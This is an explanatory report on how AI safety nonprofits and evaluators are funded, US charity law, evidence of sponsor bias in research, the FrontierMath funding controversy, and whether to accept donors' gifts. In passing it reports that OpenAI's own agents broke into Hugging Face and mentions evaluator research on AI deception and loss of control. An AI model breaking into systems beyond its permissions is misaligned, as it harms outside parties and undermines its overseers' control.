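# Funding independence and charitable status for AI safety nonprofits

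## Who funds AI safety nonprofits and what a tax-exempt charity is

AI safety nonprofits study how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm, test AI systems for signs of it, or campaign for rules to prevent it. Their work concerns the few AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that build the most capable ("frontier") models. Most of these nonprofits rely mainly on donations, and some of the richest potential donors own, work for or invest in these companies. Many of the nonprofits are charities under US tax law, which treats organisations with only a few supporters more strictly than those with many.

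Technical research labs run experiments on how AI systems fail and how to make them safer. One lab, FAR.AI, looks for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. It reports critical weaknesses even in AI systems with superhuman skill in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

Evaluators are outside organisations that test an AI developer's models or safety practices and report on them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, to learn whether developers are on track to lose control of them. Other evaluators are more specialised. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Apollo Research concentrates on deception, SecureBio on biological risks, and Transluce on "white-box" tests, which examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

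Advocacy groups, such as Encode in the United States, try to change the law. The categories overlap. For example, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a technical lab, as one of two outside investigators after OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*).

### Why the work is expensive

An evaluator has to judge a developer's argument that its model is safe. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, a page of short forum posts, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains that these arguments increasingly depend on details of how the developer trained the model and built its safeguards. METR therefore needs people who could otherwise work for an AI developer, and has to compete with developers to hire them. Research labs recruit from much the same pool.

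OpenAI's stock-based compensation averages $1.5 million per worker, the highest of any tech startup in history, according to Fore (*OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, 2026). Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough estimates of pay ranging from about $50,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher to more than $30 million for a star at a frontier developer. METR, a nonprofit, advertised a research position in 2026 with a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000 and the possibility of much more for exceptional people (*Member of Technical Staff, Research*). Its *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI labs, which may well be right, but a nonprofit has no shares to give its staff. The top of METR's advertised base salary range is less than a third of what the average OpenAI employee receives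 in stock alone.

Computing is the other large expense. Testing an agent means running it, often many times on long tasks, and a lab that trains or modifies models also has to rent chips. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that gathers data on trends in AI, received $600,000 in July 2026 just for its compute budget, according to its *Funders* page. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent a total of $380 billion on building AI tools in 2025. Nonprofits don't need to spend that much, but they have to buy computing in a market shaped by that spending.

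Evaluation costs also recur, because developers update their models and somebody has to test the new versions, preferably somebody familiar with the old ones. That takes a permanent team with its own computing resources and funding for several years at a time. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which takes its cases from Africa, found that a project grant can pay for one good evaluation but does not sustain an evaluator. For scale, FAR.AI announced more than $30 million from several funders, and Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant. The UK's government-run AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

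Advocacy groups can operate on less money because they need little computing. They still have to employ people who can argue technical points with AI developers' policy staff, and those people have other job offers too.

### The legal forms

A *nonprofit* is an organisation that exists for some purpose other than enriching owners. In the United States, state law grants nonprofit status. Most organisations must apply separately to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, for exemption from federal income tax, as its *Frequently asked questions about applying for tax exemption* explain.

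A *501(c)(3)* is named after the section of the tax code that exempts organisations with charitable, scientific or educational purposes. FindLaw's *Becoming a tax-exempt organization* notes that donors can often deduct their gifts from their taxable income. A one-dollar gift then costs the donor less than a dollar.

Every 501(c)(3) is either a *public charity* or a *private foundation*. A public charity usually draws a good part of its support from the public, government or other public charities. A private foundation typically has a single major source of money, such as one family or company, and according to the IRS's *Life cycle of a public charity/private foundation*, it mostly makes grants to others. The law presumes that a 501(c)(3) is a private foundation unless it applies and qualifies as a public charity. According to the IRS's *EO operational requirements*, foundations face extra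 restrictions, and excise taxes if they break them, because they are less open to public scrutiny. For most research labs, the classification depends on the public support test, a calculation of how widely their income is spread, so a lab with one very generous backer can be closer to private foundation status than its founders expected.

A *donor-advised fund* (DAF) is an account at a public charity. Under the IRS definition, the charity has legal control of the money once the donor gives it, but the donor keeps the privilege of recommending where it goes. For example, Epoch AI's funder page lists $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn in January 2025 as a "DAF donation", although the legal donor was the charity that held his account.

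*Fiscal sponsorship* lets a project without its own tax exemption work under an existing 501(c)(3), which receives tax-deductible gifts on its behalf. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) describes two common models. In the first, the project becomes part of the sponsor, which employs its staff, has the final say over its decisions and generally keeps 10 to 15 per cent of donations as a fee. In the second, the project stays separate and the sponsor passes donations on to it as grants, usually for a fee of 4 to 9 per cent. New AI safety groups often start with a sponsor. FAR.AI was a project of Players Philanthropy Fund for most of 2022 before incorporating that October, according to its page *We are committed to transparency*. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, also had a sponsor before it became a public charity.

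### Where the money comes from

METR's published list of supporters includes nearly every kind of funder in the field. Some are large foundations, such as Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts and the Sijbrandij Foundation. Others are pooled funds, which combine the money of many donors and choose grants on their behalf, such as those of Longview Philanthropy and the German organisation Effektiv Spenden. METR's first institutional-scale funding came through the Audacious Project, a scheme at the nonprofit TED that brings funders together to support large projects. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the money was for developing tests of whether frontier systems can act as autonomous agents, and for helping companies and governments run those tests.

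METR also names individual donors, including Dylan Field, Geoff Ralston, Steve Newman and people from the trading firm Jane Street. The UK's AI Security Institute is among its supporters, and the European Union's AI Office pays it for technical advice, which provides a small part of METR's income.

AI developers give METR no money, and METR turns away gifts from their employees. Developers do give METR free use of their models, which METR describes as significant and relies on for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Barnes counts this access among METR's remaining conflicts of interest, meaning ties that could influence its judgement or lead a reasonable outsider to think so. Free access can be worth a considerable amount even to a group that does no evaluations. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists ChatGPT and Codex access from OpenAI in March 2026 as a donation worth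 an estimated $120,000.

Other nonprofits do take developers' money as payment for work. Epoch AI lists projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including developing the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath for OpenAI. Transluce says in *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI* that it earns about 20 per cent of its funding, and it hopes to build those earnings into a sustainable business.

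METR's list gives names without amounts, so it cannot show how far the organisation depends on any one of them. Amounts can change the picture a good deal. Epoch AI's page names eight donors besides Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that was formerly Open Philanthropy, and looks at first like evidence of a broad base. Add up the gifts with figures attached, however, and Coefficient Giving accounts for about $48 million of $50 million. (The page leaves out donations under $70,000, which would shift the share only slightly unless there were a great many of them.)

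Coefficient Giving dominates the field as a whole as well. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest for people seeking grants, gives rough estimates of AI safety giving by each funder. Four funders rank among the top three in at least one of the two years:

| Funder | Main source of its money | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | $400m | $1bn |
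| Longview Philanthropy | Donors whom it advises | $60m | $350m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35m | $30m |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |

The bulletin's figures are often best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Even so, Coefficient Giving supplied more than 70 per cent of the 2025 total from all listed funders. METR is rather unusual in not naming it as a supporter. The OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is OpenAI stock, is the newest entry in the table. It went from making no AI safety grants to a projected third place within a year, though its programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.

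### A map of who pays for evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tried to trace the funding for evaluations systematically. It started from 75 public system cards, the documents in which AI developers describe how they tested a model. For every evaluation cited in the cards, the researchers identified who carried it out and then looked for that evaluator's funders.

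The researchers mapped 519 evaluations. Developers did 68 per cent of them internally, and outsiders did the other 166 or so, roughly two per card. The same few outside evaluators appear across developers, and some receive funding from developers whose models they help to evaluate. The rest of their money comes largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and the researchers found it significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

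The comparison with chance shows that the small number of funders and evaluators does not by itself explain how heavily they overlap, but it does not establish motive. Grantmakers in a small field read each other's recommendations and back groups that already have a record, and that alone would produce clustering. The concentration also does not show that any funder changed a result.

The map also omits undisclosed gifts, because the researchers could see only what evaluators and funders disclose. Developers write their own system cards, so the count also misses any outside test they do not cite. There are many outside tests. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, another 2026 ICML paper, examined 248 third-party sources on matters such as bias, privacy and labour alone. The 68 per cent is best read as describing the evidence developers choose to make public when they release a model. The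 figure is striking because governments and customers rely on the same documents.

### A stake in the answer

The people most willing to pay for AI safety work often have a stake in what it finds, as AI developers plainly do. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that outside evaluation typically happens when a developer opts in or commissions and pays for the work, and that the developer controls the terms either way. Refusing the developer's money therefore makes an evaluator only partly independent, because it still needs the developer's permission to see an unreleased model.

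Private wealth is the obvious alternative, and a growing share of it is stock in AI companies. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming a "derivative" of the valuations of the companies under scrutiny. That fits the money now on its way much better than it fits METR's present supporters, for whom it is an overstatement, since the Pew and Packard fortunes came from oil and computer hardware.

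Donors who fear AI also have a stake. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI among Jaan Tallinn's priorities, and an alarming evaluation helps that cause just as it might hurt a shareholder. Donors who work at AI developers may lean either way on regulation. Encode's *Donate* page mentions gifts from rank-and-file staff at all the frontier companies who strongly want their industry regulated.

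Governments come closest to being funders with no such interest, although many also want a thriving AI industry at home. Their support is uneven. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has substantially fewer resources than its British counterpart, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, even though most of the leading developers are in the US.

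## How funding can bias research, and the evidence that it does

A funder's stake in the answer can affect research in several ways, most of which don't involve fraud and some of which nobody notices. The best-documented cases come from tobacco, food, drugs and social media, where leaks, lawsuits and decades of study have given researchers more evidence than they have on AI.

### Routes of influence

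Funders can shape what the public learns by paying for research on some questions and not others, even if nobody alters a result. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Coca-Cola, which funds extensive research on how inactivity leads to obesity. The research may be sound, but it draws attention to exercise and away from sugar. Public research programmes can have the same bias. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* draws on internal documents to describe how officials at the US National Institute of Dental Research dealt with the sugar industry while planning a programme against tooth decay. The programme, launched in 1971, concentrated on reducing the harm that sugar does.

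Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, looked for a similar tilt in 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They found that 49 per cent had at least one author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Such ties were unusually common in papers on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in papers on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. This pattern is consistent with companies preferring research that blames users. However, the team could not tell whether the money changed researchers' topics or went to people who had already chosen them, and they did not compare findings within a topic.

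Control over publication is easier to document, because drafts survive. In the 1990s a Swiss subsidiary of the tobacco company Philip Morris sought "independent" consultants to publish articles on second-hand smoke. The first article it funded was a review of smoking and sudden infant death. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* compares the published article with an early draft, a late draft and the comments that Philip Morris executives made on the first version. It shows that the conclusions about second-hand smoke changed before publication. In a milder parallel from AI, Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google after refusing to retract a paper on problems with large language models.

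Self-censorship leaves much less evidence. A researcher who hopes for another grant can avoid an awkward question without being threatened. The nearest documented case concerns access to data rather than funding. Some social media researchers use both a platform's official data feed and "scraped" data, which they collect from public pages without the platform's help. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think that fear of losing the feed may make these researchers less willing to publish what they scrape. The fear has some basis, since X told some academics to delete all the data they held or pay $42,000 a month. It also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, after the group used scraped data to report a rise in hate speech on the platform. Nobody knows how many papers went unwritten as a result. An AI safety nonprofit with one large funder and a grant that ends next year has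 a similar reason to be cautious about what it publishes.

A company has influence even over people it does not pay if they depend on it for access. For a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, Meta worked with two academic leads who already had ties to the company. They could choose their own team, but only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta project, and Meta had to approve every experimental design. Michael Wagner, the collaboration's independent observer, called this "independence by permission". It later emerged that Meta had taken 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content on its platforms during the study. The journals' reviewers and editors did not know about them. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plans in advance, did not prevent this, because the academics could not see everything Meta was doing to the platforms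 they were studying. Evaluators of unreleased AI models have much the same problem.

Personal shareholdings can bias a researcher's judgement, whoever funds the organisation. In 2024 seventeen authors published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, an article on how governments should regulate AI. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), five of them had undisclosed positions at for-profit companies. The five included Meta's vice president of AI research and co-founders of several AI start-ups. Founders and executives normally own shares, so these authors probably stood to gain or lose from the rules they were discussing, and readers could not allow for this. An organisation can have the same kind of stake. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, on the reasoning that any gains would come when its work matters most. This is a sensible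 hedge, but it means that Epoch AI, which reports on AI progress, makes money when investors are excited about that progress.

The last route, selection, requires no pressure on anybody. Drug companies once funded and promoted scientists whose methods tended to show that anti-arrhythmic drugs, which treat irregular heartbeats, were safe and effective. The scientists could be entirely honest, but the funding advanced their careers and so spread their methods. Philosophers of science call this "industrial selection". *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) argues that technology companies use academic funding partly to find receptive academics, as tobacco companies did. In the social media study, company support was concentrated, with the top 10 per cent of authors accounting for 79 per cent of all the years of company funding and collaboration.

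Selection may well be the most important way funding biases AI safety research. A grantmaker who expects AI to cause a catastrophe will tend to find researchers who share that view more convincing, and will fund them in good faith. Selection also makes every other kind of bias harder to measure, because funding and findings will be correlated whether the money changed researchers' views or went to researchers who already held them.

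### The evidence from medicine

Medicine has by far the best evidence on whether sponsors get the results they want. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, brought much of it together in its 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. The review found 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors, and these papers covered more than 8,000 trials in total, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Two people independently extracted the data from each paper, and the team pooled the figures where they could.

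The pooled figures are *risk ratios*, which divide how often something happens in one group by how often it happens in the other. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome, industry-sponsored studies against others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
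| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |

If 50 in 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 in 100 industry-sponsored studies did. That is a real difference, though smaller than cynics might expect. The figure for harms is too uncertain to be useful.

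The reviewers found no difference between industry-sponsored and other studies in how they randomised patients, followed them up or chose which outcomes to report. The industry-sponsored studies were rather better at *blinding*, which means keeping people in the trial from knowing who gets which treatment. The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that the standard quality checks cannot explain. This fits the routes above, since a company can run a trial with sound methods and still favour its drug by comparing it with a weak rival or choosing a flattering dose.

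Some of the gap could arise without bias, because companies presumably fund the drugs most likely to work. But the reviewers also found, from six papers, that conclusions matched results less often in industry-sponsored studies than in other studies (a ratio of 0.83). Picking better drugs would not easily explain that mismatch.

The review has other limits. Nineteen papers reported the size of a treatment's effect, but too differently for the team to combine them, so the review measures how often results favoured sponsors, not how much they were exaggerated. The searches also ended in 2015, though more recent evidence points the same way. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that, among the most cited industry-sponsored trials of those years, 92 per cent of those funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, against 80 per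 cent of those with mixed funding. The paper gives this as an odds ratio of 2.9, which can make the 12-percentage-point difference seem larger than it is.

Tobacco research shows how large the effect can be when a finding threatens a whole industry. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) analysed 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. The reviews summarised much the same research, yet 39 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and authors with tobacco industry ties wrote 29 of those. The analysis accounted for peer review, topic, year and each review's quality, as rated by assessors who did not know who had written it. Only industry ties predicted the conclusion. The odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were 88 times higher for authors with industry ties, although the confidence interval runs from 16 to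 477, so the exact figure is very uncertain.

Those figures don't show whether the tobacco companies changed some authors' minds or hired people who already doubted the evidence, and they may have done both. The difference hardly mattered to the industry, because its main aim, according to a chapter from the European Environment Agency, was to generate controversy about the risks, and a sceptical review does that whatever led its author to doubt the evidence.

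### What carries over to AI safety

An AI developer that pays for a safety evaluation is in nearly the same position as a drug company that funds a trial of its own drug, since both want a favourable result. The medical evidence is therefore a fair guide to what might go wrong. The direction of any bias from donors is much less clear, because some hold AI shares and others give because they fear AI. The nonprofit also has its own interest in finding dangers, since an organisation that exists to find them will struggle to raise money if it repeatedly finds none.

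Each of these routes can bias research towards either reassuring or alarming results. A shareholder might steer money towards tests that current models pass, while a worried donor might steer it towards experiments designed to bring out deception. Researchers might play down a bad result to please the shareholder, or leave a dull one unpublished because it would disappoint the donor. Even developers do not always want reassuring results, because a report that a model is dangerously good at hacking also shows customers how capable it is at that task.

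Research on artificial sweeteners faces a similar problem, because sweetener companies gain from favourable results and sugar companies gain from unfavourable ones. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* therefore put reviews funded by competitors in a separate group. Three of the four reviews funded by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry funding. Four reviews are far too few to settle anything, but the design is the right one for AI safety. A similar analysis would sort studies by the result each funder hoped for and check whether donors alarmed about AI get alarming results as reliably as developers get reassuring ones. Until that is done, a finding that goes against the funder's interest deserves some extra weight.

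The Cochrane review also did not measure bias from philanthropy. It compared industry-sponsored studies with all others, including those funded by charities and foundations. Using it to argue that a foundation's grant biases an AI lab means applying the figures for industry sponsors to a funder from the comparison group.

No study appears to measure whether funding changes the findings of AI safety research. Among the closest, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the money behind evaluations but did not compare their results. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) measures how often other researchers cite company-funded papers and how inward-looking those papers are. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) covers research on language processing, where academics rely on companies for data and computing. Its evidence that such ties skew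 findings, however, comes from medicine and from nutrition, where one analysis found that studies fully funded by industry were seven times more likely to reach favourable conclusions.

A study like Cochrane's would be difficult to do in AI safety. Most clinical trials declare their funding, and trials of the same class of drug are often similar enough to pool. AI evaluations, however, use different tests on models that change every few months, and a handful of evaluators do most of the outside work. The lack of evidence therefore doesn't show that AI safety research is free of bias, and it doesn't support any claim about how large the bias is.

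### The FrontierMath case

The best-known funding controversy in AI evaluation concerns FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI developed for OpenAI. It consists of original problems that can take a specialist hours or days to solve. The benchmark is useful only if the answers stay secret, because a model trained on them could reproduce them without solving the problems.

Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. On 20 December OpenAI presented a new model, o3, and said it had solved more than 25 per cent of the problems, when most rival models solved about 2 per cent. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", without saying who owned the problems or who could see them.

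In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, brought the arrangement to wider attention. A few days later, Epoch AI set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and their solutions, except for 50 "holdout" problems still in preparation, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models on the benchmark and publish the scores, but it could not show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

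More than 60 mathematicians had contributed. Epoch had asked them to sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email or put them in online editors, so they had good reason to think the material would stay private. Epoch told some of them that an AI company was paying, but not which one. Many did not know that an AI company was involved.

Epoch gave two different accounts of why it had not fully disclosed the funding. Replying to the LessWrong post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote that the contract "specifically prevented" the organisation from disclosing who was funding the work or that OpenAI had access to the data. He called the result a mistake and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder. In its later statement, Epoch said that it had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly, but that nothing had stopped it from telling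 contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The accounts can both be true if the contract covered OpenAI's name but not the fact that a company was funding the work. In that case, Epoch was responsible for not telling every mathematician about the company funding, even though OpenAI's terms prevented it from naming the company.

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Several commenters wanted this in writing. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help, because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept it. Others thought training was the wrong concern, because a company that holds the problems can measure how every experimental version of a model scores on them and keep the changes that raise the score. This improves the model without any training on the answers. Some commenters believed that contributors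 had joined to help warn the world about dangerous progress and had ended up speeding it up.

In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer argued that the holdout set was an illusion, because OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve the 50 questions. Other developers could not prepare in the same way, since Epoch was not free to show them the problems. Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch test o3 independently.

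The prediction was too gloomy. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reported that Epoch published its own results for the released version of o3 on 18 April 2025, and that the model scored about 10 per cent. This does not show that OpenAI had cheated, because its December results included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. Epoch had also used a newer set of problems and probably a different testing setup, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public version was a different model. Epoch's decision to publish an unflattering result about a company that was paying it to write more problems is still some evidence against self-censorship. It does not address Romer's point about the questions, which OpenAI still owned.

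Epoch contacted the mathematicians individually and promised to tell future contributors about company funding and data access before they take part. It also promised to disclose both publicly without waiting for questions. The benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, now states that OpenAI paid for the work and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch alone owns a newer benchmark of unsolved problems, launched in July 2026. Anyone can buy access to the programs that check its answers, although OpenAI was the only customer at launch, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*.

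In June 2026 Epoch also corrected errors in 42 per cent of the original benchmark's problems. Nobody has linked the errors to OpenAI's funding. Ordinary mistakes can distort a result as much as a sponsor can, and checking who funded the work will not reveal them.

### Bias and the appearance of bias

There is no evidence that OpenAI's money changed what Epoch reported, but Epoch still lost trust. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". One LessWrong commenter objected to Epoch concealing the arrangement, though not to Epoch taking the money or OpenAI having the solutions, and predicted that people would not trust Epoch in future.

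Bias from a funding tie makes a finding less accurate even if nobody knows about the tie, and the appearance of bias makes people less likely to believe even accurate findings. An evaluator needs to avoid both, because a correct warning does little good if regulators and the public dismiss it.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that AI evaluators have a problem appearing independent. He looked at the twelve member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum, which had called for AI companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and fund charities that fund evaluators, and staff who move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of one member, Guidelight, had worked for OpenAI and for the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman borrows a test from METR's own policy, based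 on whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment. He asks readers to imagine the same network with BP and Shell in place of the AI companies.

The comparison is effective, and most people would probably be suspicious of the oil version. But he does not identify any evaluation that these ties distorted. He acknowledges that his argument concerns perception as well as influence, though he does not measure perception either. It remains an open question whether the public distrusts these evaluators or has even heard of them.

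It is also hard to say how small a tie has to be before a reasonable outsider should ignore it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues disclose in their study of social media research that Google and Meta paid for conference accommodation for team members, and that a university centre to which two of them belong has received money from Microsoft. Few readers would reject the study over these ties. The team estimates that only about one in five of the papers they examined had no industry ties among authors, editors or reviewers, so a reader who insisted on complete independence would have to ignore most of the field.

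## Arguments for accepting and for refusing a gift

A nonprofit that refuses money from an AI developer, or from someone a developer has made rich, gives up work the money could have funded. If it accepts, it may find it harder to do the work honestly or to convince others of the results. Charities and newsrooms have argued about such gifts for far longer, and most of their arguments apply to AI safety groups too.

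### The case for refusing

People who want a nonprofit to refuse a gift usually make one or more of four claims: the gift would influence the organisation's work, cost it public trust, make the donor look respectable, or make the organisation complicit in how the donor got rich. Separating these claims is useful because somebody can believe one and reject the rest, and because they require different remedies.

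Researchers tend to avoid upsetting the people who pay them, and the record of tobacco and drug research is good reason to take this seriously. But this risk justifies refusing a gift only if the organisation can't protect itself with a less drastic measure, such as limiting each donor's share of its budget or keeping donors away from its researchers. Influence is mostly an argument against large gifts, because an evaluator that gets 1 per cent of its income from a donor can annoy them without risking much of its budget.

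Public trust can suffer even if those protections work. The Tarbell Center, which supports journalists who cover AI at established newsrooms, says it keeps a strict firewall between its funding and what its fellows write. But Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reports that opponents of effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work, increasingly singled out the centre, and that the Washington Examiner ran a critical piece about its ties to donors and investors. The donors were critics of AI, so a rule against taking developers' money would not have helped.

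One worry about accepting a gift is that it buys the donor respectability. The usual example is the Sackler family, whose company Purdue Pharma was involved in the US opioid crisis and whose past gifts embarrassed institutions in Britain and America. Withers' *Major gifts and new Charity Commission guidance* describes how the law firm's charity clients have since become warier of naming things after donors, with many now wanting time limits or the right to remove an acknowledgement. This suggests accepting the money without the publicity, but an organisation that hides a donor to avoid flattering them will look much worse if somebody finds out, as Epoch AI discovered with FrontierMath. Including the donor in a public list of funders, with no press release or named programme, is probably the best compromise.

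Complicity covers two different situations. If the donor stole the money, it belongs to somebody else, and a charity that keeps it harms an identifiable victim. If the donor earned it legally, through work that the charity considers dangerous, there is nobody to return it to, and refusing it just leaves the donor richer. PauseAI UK campaigns for an international pause in AI development, but its director, Joseph Miller, is willing to accept gifts from people who work at AI companies. He thinks it plausible that some of their jobs help his cause, and says that his opinion of a well-meaning donor is no reason to stop them from helping.

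### The case for accepting

The most obvious reason to accept a gift is urgency. AI developers replace their models every few months, so an evaluator that spends a year looking for a donor with fewer conflicts of interest will miss several models. This argument is strong for a group with no other offers, but weak for one that could raise the same sum elsewhere within a few months.

Whether to accept a gift also depends on what the donor would otherwise do with the money. Someone who has already set aside a sum for AI safety will probably give it to another group in the field, so the field loses little from one refusal. But a company can spend the money on lobbying or advertising, or keep it.

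Another argument for accepting is that an unrestricted gift, which the recipient can spend as it likes, gives the donor no control. This is true legally, but a recipient hoping for another gift next year may still defer to the donor's wishes. The argument is therefore strongest for one-off donations and for organisations that could lose the donor without laying anybody off.

Richard Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, argues against vetting donors for their politics or business practices. Tofel was the first employee and later the president of ProPublica, an investigative newsroom that depends on donations. He argues that a newsroom with a list of banned donors invites doubt about whether it can cover those people fairly, and seems to endorse everyone who is not on the list. He would have accepted a cheque from the Koch interests, although none came. He also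 sees little sense in refusing gifts just because they come from corporations, since nearly all large donors got their money from a successful corporation.

*Dick Tofel on Protecting Editorial Independence in Nonprofit Journalism* (Cattel, 2026) reports that Tofel compared donors to advertisers when speaking to a group of journalists on a Harvard fellowship. The more professional newspapers long ago developed rules to keep advertisers out of news decisions, and he thinks those rules adapt easily to donors. He is more suspicious of governments because, in his experience, legislators expect something in return for what they fund.

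Still, Tofel has serious reservations about OpenAI, which has become the largest corporate supporter of American journalism, giving newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years. He thinks OpenAI almost certainly regards the money as marketing, meant to spread its products and perhaps soften demands for regulation or taxes, though he does not tell newsrooms to turn it down. The terms of one gift fit this reading. OpenAI's original 2023 deal with the American Journalism Project included $5 million in funds and $5 million in technology credits, and Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reports that the renewed deal will give more newsrooms access to the business versions of ChatGPT.

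The money is also trivial to OpenAI. Tofel says the company spent about as much trying to influence a single congressional primary in Manhattan as it gave newsrooms over several years through the Lenfest Institute, one of its intermediaries. He expects the gifts to stop one day, as Facebook's did, and notes that news organisations are fighting OpenAI in court over its use of their articles. He advises leaving the money out of any long-term plan, naming the AI company behind a gift even when it arrives through an intermediary, and spending correspondingly more on holding AI companies to account. (He discloses that the Lenfest Institute and the American Journalism Project are occasional clients of his.) He worries much less about gifts from individuals who got rich from AI, since there will be many such donors with different motives.

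Tofel's view applies only partly to AI evaluators. A newspaper covers thousands of subjects, and most of its advertisers rarely appear in its stories. An evaluator may cover five companies. If those companies also fund it, it is more like a car magazine whose only advertisers are car makers, and rules that work for a newspaper may not be enough.

His point about endorsement is also weaker when a refusal has nothing to do with the donor's character. A judge who withdraws from her brother's trial isn't calling him a criminal or vouching for the defendants in her other cases. Similarly, an evaluator can refuse gifts from the companies it tests without judging them or anyone else.

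### A simple model of the choice

Suppose that the value of an organisation's work is its output multiplied by the trust that people place in it. A report that nobody believes is then worth nothing, and so is a trusted organisation that never publishes. If a gift raises output by a fraction *x* and lowers trust by a fraction *y*, it multiplies the value of the work by (1 + *x*)(1 − *y*). The organisation should accept when

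(1 + *x*)(1 − *y*) > 1, which is the same as *y* < *x* / (1 + *x*).

| Rise in output (*x*) | Break-even loss of trust (*y*) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 40% | 29% |
| 100% | 50% |
| 300% | 75% |

The break-even loss of credibility is always proportionally smaller than the rise in output, because lost trust devalues all of the organisation's work, including the work it would have done without the gift. A gift that doubles output still reduces the total value of that work if the organisation loses more than half of its credibility.

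To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI developer offers an evaluator a gift that would raise its output by 40 per cent. The evaluator reports on an unreleased model that hardly anybody else can test, so readers rely mostly on its word. If accepting the gift would reduce their trust by 35 per cent, the value of the evaluator's work, measured as output multiplied by trust, would fall to 1.4 × 0.65 = 0.91 of what it was, and the evaluator should refuse.

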